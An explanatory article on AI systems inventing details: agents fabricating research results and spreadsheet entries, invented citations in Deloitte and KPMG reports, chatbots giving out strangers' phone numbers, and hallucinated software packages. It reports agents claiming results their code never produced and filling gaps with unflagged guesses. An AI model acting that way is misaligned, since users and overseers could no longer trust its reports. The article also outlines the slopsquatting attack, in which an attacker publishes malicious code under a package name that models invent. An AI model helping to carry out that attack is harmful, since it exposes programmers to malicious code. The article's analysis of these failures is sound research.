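The cost comparison is more misleading, because it leaves out the time a person needs to check the agent's work. In the study, freelancers who handed a whole task to an AI tool worked 17.7% more slowly than those who used no AI, partly because they had to check and correct its output. The checking programs also had an advantage over most employers, because each came with its task and already specified what counted as a correct result. A manager who asks an agent to enter expenses usually has no correct set to compare them with.

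### Research results with no calculation behind them

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones can also report results they never obtained. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from published scientific papers and ran each with eight combinations of a model and the software around it. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An agent received a description of an unsolved problem and had to plan a study, find sources, run the analysis and write a report without human help.

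According to Fei and colleagues, an agent may claim a result that its own code does not produce, or describe a method that its logs show it never ran. The failures they catalogued recurred in all eight combinations, including those with the strongest models.

An agent's code may calculate a result from invented numbers. For example, an effect size is often the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. If a study has 50 patients in each group and a standard deviation of 6, and an agent invents averages of 24.1 and 20.5, the effect size is (24.1 − 20.5) / 6 = 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.0.

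That wide interval allows only for the chance differences that arise when researchers study 100 patients instead of everyone. A reader might take its width as a sign of caution, even though it doesn't account for the possibility that nobody measured the averages.

The February 2026 gentic.news article *Claude Code's Autonomous Fabrication Spree Raises Critical AI Safety Questions* says that Anthropic's coding agent published fabricated technical claims on at least eight platforms over 72 hours. The article is AI-generated, relies on a single GitHub complaint and does not quote any of the claims, so it does not establish that any of this happened.

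### Why nobody notices an invented number

When an agent emails an invented address, the message may bounce within minutes, but nothing similar flags an invented number in a spreadsheet. The software uses the number like any other, so the results are calculated correctly from a false entry.

Suppose an employee gives an agent five receipts from a business trip that had a budget of $700. The agent can read four of them, but the restaurant bill is too blurred, so it enters a likely amount.

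| Item | On the receipts | In the agent's spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | $38.00 | $38.00 |
| Hotel | $412.00 | $412.00 |
| Train | $96.00 | $96.00 |
| Restaurant | $64.50 | $146.50 (invented) |
| Parking | $27.00 | $27.00 |
| **Total** | **$637.50** | **$719.50** |
| Average per receipt | $127.50 | $143.90 |
| Compared with budget | $62.50 under | $19.50 over |

Because the agent invented one number, four are now wrong, and the employee appears to have overspent. A manager who sees only the right-hand column, without the note in brackets, can check every formula and find no mistake. The invented amount is also an ordinary price for a business dinner. Only the receipt would show that it is wrong, and if someone copies the total into a quarterly report, its readers will not see the restaurant's row.

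The agent has to say that an amount is missing. If it only left the cell empty, the spreadsheet's sum function would ignore that cell and give a total of $573.00, which is also wrong and looks just as final.

*DUET* (2026), a paper about developing a solver agent and a grader agent together, includes a rule for spreadsheet agents that lack a number or cannot read the file that contains it. The agent should put a value in a separate cell clearly labelled as an assumption, make the other formulas refer to that cell, and mention the assumption in both the spreadsheet's notes and its final reply. The manager would then know that the total depended on a guess, and could correct the spreadsheet by changing one number.

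The rule also covers dates, delivery times, quantities and names, and it forbids agents from estimating some unreadable fields while leaving others as placeholders. Mixing the two can be worse than estimating every unreadable field, because a reader who sees a few placeholders will assume that the agent read everything else.

*DUET* also tells agents to compare their results with any total given in the source. If the employee's card statement showed $637.50 for the trip, the agent's total would be $82 too high, and somebody would know to look for an error. The agent could also have used the statement to calculate the restaurant bill by subtracting the four receipts it could read, which would give a figure of $64.50 based on evidence.

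Without an independent total, a checker has to go back to the files the agent worked from. Fei and colleagues found that many failures were not visible in an agent's final report, so they built a checking agent that could open the data, read the logs and run the code. They compared it with a language model that read only the transcript, using 50 runs in which human experts had already marked the failures. The checking agent found 80.7% of those failures, compared with 63.5% for the model. Those percentages cover all 45 types of failure in the study, from poor planning to unsupported claims, and they do not give a separate figure for invented numbers.

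## How did invented sources and statistics get into consultancy and government reports?

In 2025 Deloitte and KPMG, two of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, published three reports citing works that did not exist or did not support the text. Australia's employment department and the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador each paid for one. KPMG published the third itself, to show how companies were using AI agents. Invented references should be easier to catch than invented numbers, because readers can look up the cited work.

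In the Australian case, Deloitte's staff used chatbots, not an agent, to complete the references. The tools behind the other two reports are unknown, though KPMG's staff may have used an AI research tool, which searches the web and writes up what it finds. The problem still resembles the agent cases. A footnote has parts that someone must fill in, like the recipient field of an email, and a model can fill them in without having seen the source.

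### What Deloitte used AI for in Australia

In December 2024, the department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated set of rules for penalising jobseekers, for example by suspending their benefits, when they miss appointments or other obligations. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) says that Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then found multiple errors in it. Rudge told Accounting Times that fake titles cited in the report were obvious to anyone who knew the work of the researchers named (*Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm*, 2025).

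In October, the department put a corrected version online, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used a "tool chain" based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Tadros and Karp reported that Deloitte used it for "traceability and documentation gaps", which sounds as if the firm had asked a model to fill in missing documents.

The tool probably had a different purpose. *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report* quotes Deloitte's fuller explanation that the tool helped to assess "whether system code state can be mapped to business requirements". For example, if the software suspends a benefit after a missed appointment, reviewers have to find the rule that authorises the suspension. If nobody recorded the connection, there is a gap in traceability. The review found a lack of traceability between the framework's rules and the legislation, according to Graphic Online's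 *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*. So the tool was apparently meant to find gaps in the department's documentation, and Deloitte had no reason to use it to write footnotes.

The invented references had a different source, which Deloitte explained in a letter of 2 September 2025, released by the Department of Finance (2025) under freedom of information law. The employment department had agreed to the code analysis in advance. But just before issuing its reports, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house chatbot, for two "publishing related tasks": to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations" according to a style guide. Deloitte wrote that its investigation had confirmed the tools caused errors in the citations.

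Rudge did not have this letter when he commented on the corrected report. He concluded that "the core analysis was done by an AI" and that nobody could trust the recommendations. Deloitte had used AI in a central part of the review, but the fake references came from a different use of AI. Deloitte had disclosed only the use its client had approved, so readers understandably blamed the wrong tool.

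In the letter, Deloitte claimed to have told the employment department what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, replied on 8 September that this was untrue (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised for "poorly transcribed citations and references" but had never mentioned AI as the cause. She also noted that the firm had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

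Rishniw asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. A department spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that the firm had returned the money.

Deloitte's accounts of its own checking are hard to reconcile. In the September letter, it said that staff had reviewed the chatbots' output and corrected some errors but missed others. In a letter of apology dated 14 October (Deloitte, 2025), chief executive Joanne Gorton wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Perhaps somebody checked the footnotes, but less thoroughly than the firm's rules required. An unnamed source told Tadros and Karp that an internal review had blamed human error and reached no conclusion about AI. The September letter is better evidence, since Deloitte wrote it to a government department and had little to gain from admitting that AI was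 involved.

### How a model completes a reference

Suppose a consultant's draft footnote reads only "Crawford on the rule of law and welfare", and the consultant tells a chatbot to complete it. The style guide requires a full name, title, publisher, year and page.

1. Lisa Burton Crawford is a law professor at the University of Sydney, so the model can supply the full name.
2. Crawford did write a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. A title that starts with the same words and ends with something about welfare is therefore a likely continuation.
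3. Federation Press published the real book, so it is a natural choice of publisher for the imaginary one.
4. The model adds a recent year and a short page range, because finished footnotes have them.

The invented citation follows the style guide perfectly. It also looks right to a reader who knows a little about the field, because most of its parts are real. Lawyers have submitted invented cases to courts for much the same reason.

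Deloitte's report contained several kinds of faulty reference. The examples below come from a second release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which includes a check of the footnotes by department staff.

| Reference in Deloitte's report | What was real | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A 2021 book by Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* | The author, the publisher and the start of the title | No such book exists |
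| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams in the *University of New South Wales Law Journal* | The author and the journal | No such article exists |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State" | The author, journal, year and issue | The article has a different title, "Automation and conditionality" |
| A 2014 speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" | There is a Justice Perry, and a Dr Natalie Cujes | The name combines two people, and checkers could not find the speech |
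| A 2021 citation for the court case *Amato v Commonwealth* | The case | The citation belongs to an unrelated migration case |

The Carney reference could be a badly garbled version of a correct one, while the article by Adams does not exist. A reader would have to look up both to tell the difference.

Page numbers made the invented books more convincing, because a page range normally means that somebody has opened the book. Deloitte's final report cited another of them, a study of the welfare agency Centrelink attributed to Crawford, in six footnotes with six different page ranges, from 45–6 to 122–5.

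Deloitte said its staff had given the chatbot "the complete source list" along with the draft citations, which does not fully explain the wrong titles. Either the list was incomplete or already wrong, or the model replaced correct titles in its prompt. That last failure would be worse than inventing a missing title.

Two footnotes suggest that someone had also used a chatbot to look for sources. In the department's copy, one ends with the name of the government's digital services website followed by "+10", and another repeats the department's web domain with "+2" after it each time. ChatGPT labels sources from its web searches this way, and users can copy the labels along with an answer. Both footnotes referred to real government material, so a web search may have worked better than asking a model to complete a reference from memory.

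The invented quotation came from the other task, if Deloitte's account is right. Deanna Amato had sued the Australian government over robodebt, a scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients. Deloitte quoted "Justice Davis" as saying, in paragraphs 25 and 26 of the ruling, that the burden of showing a debt "rests on the decision-maker", and cited paragraphs 47 to 50 in a footnote. The judge's name is Davies, and her orders don't contain the quotation and have fewer than 25 paragraphs.

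Deloitte said it used the chatbot to shorten a summary that staff had already prepared. Shortening a text should not produce a new quotation with paragraph numbers. Either the quotation was already in the prepared summary, which would leave open who wrote it, or the model added it because summaries of court cases usually quote the judge. The original prompt would show which of these happened.

### Why checking the footnotes did not help

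The employment department looked at the footnotes before publication. On 1 July 2025, three days before the date on the report, an official sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues" in the draft. Nine of the twelve items were broken links, and the rest concerned page numbers. This kind of check is more likely to flag a real web page that has moved than an invented book, because the reference to the book has no link to break.

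After the *Australian Financial Review* asked about the report in August, department staff rechecked the footnotes and tried to find each source. They marked about a third of the roughly 140 entries for the final report as needing review. For around half of those, they could not find the source or decided that it did not exist. The rest had smaller errors, such as a wrong year, a misspelt name or an outdated version of a document.

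That is a useful error rate for a real report, but it is not a count of AI inventions. People also get years and names wrong, and repeated footnotes inflate the total (the nonexistent Centrelink book accounts for six entries). Some sources the checkers could not find may exist.

The checkers also missed errors. Deloitte had cited one ombudsman's report five times with the wrong number, and they marked three of those footnotes for review and two as accurate. In a shorter companion document, Deloitte had cited a real article by Carney as appearing in the *Monash University Law Review*. The checkers marked this as accurate, an easy mistake when the author and title are real, but the corrected version, Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), lists the journal as the *UNSW Law Journal Forum*.

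Deloitte then carried out what it called a comprehensive independent review, under its chief risk officer, and delivered new versions on 26 September. The reference list shrank from 141 sources to 127. A further corrected version replaced the final report on 3 February 2026, according to the web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

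### A study of recruitment costs that nobody published

Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a ten-year hiring plan for Newfoundland and Labrador's health system. The provincial government valued the contract at C$1.1 million in *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded* (2023). The price was C$1.6 million by the time The Independent published *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*. The province released the 526-page plan in May 2025, and The Independent reported in November that some of the research papers the plan cited did not exist.

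"The cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada" never appeared in any journal. According to CTV News, Deloitte cited it as a journal article on the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers inside the province instead of overseas. Fortune (2025) adds that Deloitte used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness and credited real researchers with papers they had not worked on.

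The title describes exactly the study a consultant writing this plan would want. A real search might have turned up a study of nurses in another province, or one that measured retention but not cost, and the consultant would have had to explain its relevance. An invented study needs no such explanation, so a perfect match ought to make a reader more suspicious.

The province asked Deloitte to check its work. The firm admitted that the citations were wrong but stood by the plan, according to Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*. It was the province's second such case in a few months. In September, Radio-Canada had reported false citations in the final report of the Education Accord, a plan for the province's schools.

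### Real sources that did not mention AI agents

KPMG's errors were mostly in how it cited real sources. In October 2025, it published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, which presented an annual study of customer experience and short case studies of companies in different countries. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, checked all 45 references. It reported in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that five pointed accurately to real sources, 28 loosely matched a real source but had a false title or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

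The headline figure, "only five out of 45", makes the references sound more fictional than they were. For example, KPMG cited one press release as "AI Analytics with Scintilda", while Walmart's page is called "Introducing Scintilla". GPTZero classed 16 of the 28 as hallucinations and was unsure about the other 12, often giving the same reason for both verdicts, that the title was wrong. But a careless person can also paraphrase a title. GPTZero's argument that no person would do so this consistently is reasonable, though the company has a commercial interest in the finding.

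Its second check is more revealing. For each reference it could trace, GPTZero asked whether the source supported what KPMG had written. Putting its two sets of verdicts together gives this:

| Quality of the reference | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong title or other details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Too vague to trace (12) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

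Only one of the 45 references, about a chatbot at the Turkish bank İşbank, was accurate and fully supported its claim. Of the references with wrong details, 11 led to a source that supported the claim. Five accurate references are too few to calculate a meaningful rate, but they show that a reader could confirm a source exists and still come away with a false claim.

The unsupported claims went wrong in several ways:

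- KPMG cited a Microsoft customer story about the Dutch telecoms company KPN as an example of agentic AI. The "agents" in the story are people.
- For its claims about AI agents at the East Japan Railway Company, KPMG cited a press release from 2019 that does not mention AI at all.
- KPMG wrote that the Austrian electricity company Verbund was using AI agents for real-time analysis. The source is about Verbund's investment in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up, and does not mention AI agents either.

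Some verdicts in GPTZero's table are weaker than others. One reference failed because its footnote seemed to appear two paragraphs too late, which is more likely a layout error than an invention. Another received only partial credit because GPTZero thought no human researcher would have chosen such a poor source. That reason is unrelated to whether the source supports the claim.

Independent evidence supports the most important verdicts, though. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, the Financial Times verified the errors. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also disputed what KPMG had written about them. GPTZero had marked the source for each of the four as not supporting the claim, although the UBS reference itself was one of the five accurate ones. Going Concern noted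 that KPMG took the report down in 2026, and that GPTZero had earlier found made-up sources in a report by EY Canada, part of another Big Four firm.

GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool tried too hard to satisfy a request for examples of agentic AI, which would explain the pattern well. If someone asks such a tool for a company that uses AI agents in each of twenty countries, for some countries it may find only a bank with an ordinary chatbot or a railway with a travel app. It can report that it found no good example, or it can describe the app as an agent and cite the railway's web page. The tool is missing an example that fits the request, and a more careful citation would not supply one.

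This explanation depends on guesswork about KPMG's methods. An employee could have exaggerated the case studies and used AI only for the references. GPTZero's detector rated several of the case studies as likely AI-generated, which is evidence against this, but the rating is an estimate and cannot show where a false claim came from.

### Were the findings unaffected?

Deloitte defended its recommendations in both cases. In Australia, it wrote that the corrections "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". In Canada, it told The Independent that it "firmly stands behind the recommendations" (*Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*). This could be true, because a consultant may reach a conclusion from good evidence and then attach a bad footnote to it. Testing the defence would mean checking what else supports each sentence that has an invented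 reference.

Much of the Australian review had ample support besides the invented sources. Deloitte's staff examined the software, interviewed officials and read the department's records, and many of the footnotes refer to those interviews and files. Whether the code has a defect does not depend on whether a law professor wrote a book that the report cites. Tadros and Karp also mention a critical report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which found that hundreds of benefit suspensions had been unlawful. Rudge had told them that the recommendations could not be trusted, but Graphic Online reports that he hesitated to call the whole Deloitte report illegitimate, because its conclusions agreed with other evidence.

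The defence is much weaker for the passages that relied on academic and legal sources. On 22 August, the day the newspaper first asked, Deloitte drafted a press statement saying that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". That evening it sent the department a list of corrected references. If the firm had simply mangled some titles, each imaginary work should have had a real counterpart with the same content. Carney's article did. The others did not:

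- Deloitte replaced all six references to the imaginary Centrelink book with a single chapter that Crawford wrote with two colleagues, about laws and machines. The six page ranges disappeared.
- It replaced the imaginary article by Adams, on regulating behaviour through social security, with a real one by Adams about the office of Australia's information commissioner. It put "Cf" in front, which tells the reader to compare a source instead of relying on it, and added a second article by other authors.

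It looks like someone found these by searching for other work by the same author. A consultant who had read a source and garbled its title would have known which source it was.

Rudge noticed something similar in the October version, where five or more real references sometimes replaced one fake. He took this to mean that the original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source". In the companion document, for example, one footnote originally cited two works, an article by Carney and the Centrelink book, which does not exist. The corrected footnote cites nine works to support a statement that Deloitte had reviewed the academic literature on administrative law and automation.

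Adding real sources afterwards can still improve a report, because a sentence they support is now justified, whatever the author had read when writing it. But a client who pays for a literature review expects the reading to come before the conclusions. Deloitte also warned in the corrected document that it had "not attempted to verify these sources independently" unless it said otherwise. Such disclaimers are common, but it is odd to keep one in a document reissued because of sources that did not exist.

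In its letter of 22 August, Deloitte told the department that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". This was wrong. Five days later, the newspaper asked about the quotation attributed to the judge, which was in Deloitte's summary of the case and not just in a footnote. The quotation mattered more than a book title because it stated who has to prove that a debt exists, and a reader could have relied on it as the law. The legal principle may be sound, but the judge did not state it in the paragraphs Deloitte cited.

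The corrected companion document also contains wrong statistics. Deloitte wrote that about 194,670 people had their payments suspended in the last quarter of 2024, "or on average, 48,667 per month". The average should be 64,890, because a quarter has three months and a person or a program had divided by four. The same mistake affects the figure for demerit points, which Deloitte gave as 48,228 a month instead of 64,305.

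These averages are miscalculated rather than invented, since anyone can redo the division from the quarterly totals in the document. There is no evidence that AI produced them, and people make this kind of mistake too. But they understate the monthly number of penalties by 25% in a document that was meant to tell the government how its penalty system was working. Deloitte's review apparently concentrated on the references.

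The Newfoundland plan is the harder case for Deloitte because whether it is cheaper to train and keep local nurses or to recruit them abroad depends on numbers. Suppose a plan recommends local recruitment because a study found that it saves C$20,000 per nurse. If the study does not exist, the recommendation needs another source for that figure or a different argument. Deloitte may have had one, since a 526-page plan presumably drew on much other material. To show that its conclusions were unaffected, the firm would have to say what other evidence it had for each cost comparison.

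This defence does not work for KPMG's case studies, because their findings were the companies' supposed uses of AI. The annual customer study could still be sound, since it did not depend on whether Verbund uses agents. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, warns that errors in reports like KPMG's spread as "secondary hallucinations", because people and AI systems treat the large consulting firms as reliable. Someone who cited KPMG for the claim about Verbund would have given a correct reference to a real report, so checking the reference would not have revealed the error.

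## What happens when an invented number or address belongs to someone?

A made-up book title leads a reader nowhere, but a made-up phone number may ring in somebody's pocket. An invented number, address or username can have three outcomes:

- **It leads nowhere.** Most of the email addresses that the AI Village's agents made up seem to have ended this way.
- **It already belongs to a stranger**, who receives calls, messages or money meant for someone else.
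- **Somebody registers it later** to catch the people a model sends there.

In the best documented cases involving strangers, a chat assistant rather than an agent supplied the number, and a person decided to use it. An agent with a phone or messaging tool could make the same mistake and contact the stranger without a person deciding to.

### The train company's helpline

In a case that became public in June 2025, Barry Smethurst was trying to get from Saddleworth to Manchester by train and asked Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp for the customer service number of the train company, TransPennine Express. It gave him the mobile number of James Gray, who was nearly 170 miles away in Oxfordshire and had nothing to do with the company.

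Smethurst thought it looked like a private number and asked where it came from. The assistant contradicted itself repeatedly, as Fabbri, in *Meta’s Chatbot Shares Private Phone Number by Mistake*, recounts. Its answers ran roughly as follows:

1. It should not have shared the number, and they should get back to his train query.
2. The number was fictional and belonged to nobody.
3. It had mistakenly taken the number from a database.
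4. It had not used a database, and had generated digits in the format of a UK mobile number.

These answers are no better as evidence than the confession of Replit's agent, and for the same reason.

Meta replied that it does not train the assistant on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp, or on their private conversations. It also pointed out that Gray's number was publicly available online and had the same first five digits as the train company's real one.

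Meta's two facts together help explain how the assistant produced the number. UK mobile numbers have 11 digits and start with 07, so there are at most a thousand possible five-digit openings. If the assistant had copied some published mobile number, its opening would have been unlikely to match the real one. Picking the last six digits at random after the correct opening would have given a million possible numbers, few of them published. Most likely, the model began writing the real number and then switched to a similar one from its training text.

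The OECD's incident monitor lists the case as *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). The word "leaks" implies that the system held the number. But even a number partly recalled from training text is an invented detail if nothing in the conversation connected it to the train company.

An earlier case also involved a published number. Strangers added Rob Price, a reporter at Business Insider, to a WhatsApp group and asked him questions in Spanish. They had saved his number as "Meta AI". According to Futurism, the chatbot kept giving out his number.

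### One engineer and many businesses

Gray's number came up in one conversation, but a Spanish engineer called Fernando received at least eight calls and messages between August and October 2026 from people looking for different businesses. The first was from a woman who wanted a refund from an online pharmacy. Pérez Colomé (2026) reports in *El extraño caso del hombre* that she sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash model gave his number as the pharmacy's. Others asked about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and a car wash. A Russian cook looking for restaurant work had got the number from ChatGPT.

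Callers also revealed private information. One woman sent Fernando her name, her photo and details of a gynaecological treatment she wanted, believing she was writing to a clinic.

The models may have found Fernando's number online or made it up. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it used to belong to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the models picked it up from business pages. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have generated it without any such listing, because they are more likely to produce some sequences of digits than others. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that Google also called it a possible hallucination, and that an ordinary web search for the number found nothing.

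A model choosing evenly among all possible Spanish mobile numbers would almost never repeat one by chance, because they have nine digits and begin with 6 or 7, which allows up to 200 million of them. The variety of businesses slightly favours Hernández-Orallo's explanation, since a listing for one former company should attract one kind of customer. But the number could have belonged to a web designer who left it on many clients' pages. The failed search does not rule out an old listing either, because a page can disappear from the web after a company has trained a model on it.

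Two companies' models could produce the same number without having read it anywhere, because different models tend to invent the same details. Qué!'s *La IA siempre inventa los mismos nombres falsos* (2026) reports that AI systems keep producing the same fictional people, such as Marcus Chen. The office shop's agent and one of Ratliff's agents both invented a colleague called Sarah.

*‘AI gave me your number’* (Cuthbertson, 2026) reports a similar but weaker case from the spring, in which an anonymous Reddit user described more than a month of calls from people who wanted a lawyer, a locksmith or a product designer and said Google's AI had given them the number. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out Your Real Phone Number* (Freiberger) describes an Israeli case in which no correct number existed, because the company, PayBox, has no WhatsApp support line.

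AI systems sometimes give out wrong numbers that they did not invent. Staff at the Australian bank CBA used ChatGPT to find a number for the chair maker Secretlab and gave a customer the number of an unrelated firm called Secret Lab. hey.paris' *CBA has been naughty, and too reliant on their AI boyfriend* gives Secret Lab's side of the story. Criminals also plant numbers in reviews and comments, labelled as an airline's reservations line, for AI systems to find and repeat.

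The available surveys do not separate these causes. Virgin Media O2 found that 13% of Britons say a search engine or AI tool has shown them a fake customer service number, but that figure includes planted numbers and ordinary search results. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, tested seven models with 178 prompts about brands. It counted a number as wrong if it did not match the brand's customer service page, so an old number from a directory would count as wrong, just as an invented one would. Seer's figures also appear inconsistent, since it gives 64% accuracy overall but 68% for the worst model. They could be consistent if the 64% is a share of all prompts, including the 9% that produced no number.

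### How likely is an invention to reach a person?

Suppose a country's mobile numbers have a fixed prefix followed by eight digits, which allows 100 million numbers, and that 40 million of them are in use. A number chosen at random then has a 40% chance of reaching somebody. If an agent invents five different numbers at random, the chance that at least one belongs to a person is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

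A model doesn't pick numbers evenly at random, so the chance that an invented number belongs to someone could be higher or lower than random choice would give. But enough of the possible phone numbers are in use that trying them one after another is a practical way to find people. Techlore, which makes a privacy podcast, covered a WhatsApp weakness that exposed 3.5 billion accounts to this method.

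The share of possible strings in use is a much weaker guide to whether an invented email address or payment username belongs to someone. Almost every random string of 12 letters is unused, but a model writes likely names, and people choose likely names too. The address maria.lopez@example.org reaches someone only if the organisation has a Maria Lopez and uses that format. A payment username made from an ordinary name or a common word may well be taken, because all of an app's users choose from the same set of usernames.

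| Invented detail | Is a plausible one likely to be in use? | Who can claim an unused one? |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile number | Often, depending on the share of numbers in use | A phone company's next customer |
| Email address at an organisation | Only if the name and format match | Only the organisation |
| Payment username | Often, if it is a common name or phrase | Any new user |
| Web domain | Often, if it is short | Anyone who pays a yearly fee |
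| Software package name | Sometimes | Anyone, usually for free |

The last column matters for the third outcome because anyone can register an unused web domain or package name in a few minutes. A fraudster would struggle to obtain a particular phone number, and cannot create a mailbox at a charity's domain.

### Why would anyone register a name that a model made up?

In 2025, the security company Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 where to log in to the websites of 50 brands. The model produced 131 different hostnames (the part of a web address that identifies the site). According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the brands did not control 34% of them. Nearly 30% of all the hostnames were unregistered, parked or otherwise inactive, and another 5% belonged to unrelated businesses. A fraudster could buy one of the unregistered domains, copy the brand's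 login page and collect passwords.

The 34% is a share of the 131 hostnames, which Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Models Mislead Users on Login URLs* specifies were unique, so it does not measure the share of users whom the model would send to the wrong site. If a model gave a bank's correct address 99 times and a wrong one once, a list of unique addresses would contain one of each, and half the list would be wrong. A fraudster also could not tell from the list which mistake is common enough to be worth buying the address for.

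Software packages provide better evidence on repetition. A package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, usually with a single command. For *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), 16 models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, and 19.7% of the packages they recommended did not exist. Socket, a software security company, reports averages of 21.7% for open-source models and 5.2% for commercial ones.

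The models produced 440,445 invented recommendations but only about 205,000 different names, so each name appeared slightly more than twice on average. The researchers took prompts that had led to invented names and ran each one ten more times. In these reruns, 43% of the names came back every time, while 39% never did.

Repetition makes an attack possible. USENIX, the association that published the study, also carries the researchers' own description of how it would work:

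1. An attacker asks a model for code and finds a package name in the answer that nobody has registered.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under that name.
3. Another programmer asks for similar code, and the model suggests the same name.
4. The programmer installs the package, which now exists, and the attacker's code runs.

Suppose a model invents a package name in 500 conversations. With a single free registration made in advance, an attacker can trick at most one programmer if every name is different, but up to 200 if 200 of the conversations produce the same name. The registration also removes the most obvious warning, because an install command that used to fail now succeeds. A coding agent with shell access can run that command itself, and it would see only that the installation had worked.

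### Do newer models still invent the same names?

Newer models invent fewer packages than the average model in the 2025 study, but the best results have hardly changed. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the test on five models and found that the share of invented package mentions ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in the original study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%.

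Prompts written by a language model led to invented names in about 5% of mentions, compared with 2% to 3% for prompts based on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help. The lower figures are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

The five models had 127 invented names in common, according to *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026). "Slopsquatting" is the security industry's term for registering such names. In April 2026, 53 of the 127 were still unregistered. Someone who registered one of those could attack users of products from at least three companies without knowing which assistant they used.

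*WildCode Revisited* (2025), by contrast, concluded that newer models tend to make one-off mistakes instead of converging on a single invented package. It tested five newer models on prompts from real conversations and found 47 invented names among 403 Python modules. Both conclusions can be true, because most invented names may never recur but an attacker needs only the few that do. Repeating a prompt is a better way to find those names than collecting answers to many different prompts.

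Small models still invent packages much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), all eight models invented some packages, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 49% of its Ruby packages. Larger models in the same families had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower.

Users can also supply the false name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models a prompt from a user on a deadline who needed the npm package "dotenv-vault-lite", which does not exist. Sixteen answered as if it did, and one of them gave an install command, configuration options and a security tip. When asked about another fictional package, the model with the lowest error rate in the study attributed it to Microsoft, which would give a programmer less reason to check. An attacker could spread a false name in a forum and rely on models to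 confirm it, instead of waiting for a model to repeat a name it had invented.

### Whose Venmo account was it?

Any of the three outcomes could have followed when the office shop's agent made up a payment account. If nobody had registered the name, customers could not have paid and would probably have complained. If it belonged to a stranger, a payment could have gone through, and the customer would have thought the bill was settled. The third outcome, a fraudster registering the name, is the least likely. The agent gave the name only to the shop's customers, who worked for Anthropic, so a fraudster outside the company would not have known it.

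There is no record of a stranger being paid or suffering a loss. A Venmo search would show whether anyone has the username now, but not whether anyone had it in the spring of 2025.

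## Why do agents invent a detail instead of asking for it?

Several of the agents described so far made up details when they could have asked somebody. The office shop's agent could put questions to Andon Labs for free, and Ash was on the phone with Ratliff, who knew the true state of his company. Why they didn't ask depends partly on how companies train and instruct their models, and partly on what the agent was missing, because asking helps only if somebody has the answer.

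### What was the agent missing?

| Missing input | Clearest case | Explanation that fits best | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never supplied.** A correct value existed, but nobody gave it to the agent | Charity staff's email addresses | The email tool needed a recipient, and a typical address was easy to write | Look for the address, ask for it, or leave the email unsent |
| **Lost or not looked up.** The agent had access to the value | The true state of Sloth Surf, which was in Ash's memory document | The agent did not find the facts, and the call required an update | Search its notes before answering |
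| **Unreadable or blocked.** The agent had a source but could not use it | The scanned bills | Training may reward a finished spreadsheet more than a reported problem | Try another way of reading the bills, then report the failure |
| **Nonexistent.** No correct value existed | A sighting in the Philadelphia homicide | The task the agent had chosen presupposed a witness | Choose another task |

The evidence is best for the bills, because Wang and colleagues later got the same agent to read them correctly. It is fairly good for the police tip, where the agent's instructions and the text of the tip are public.

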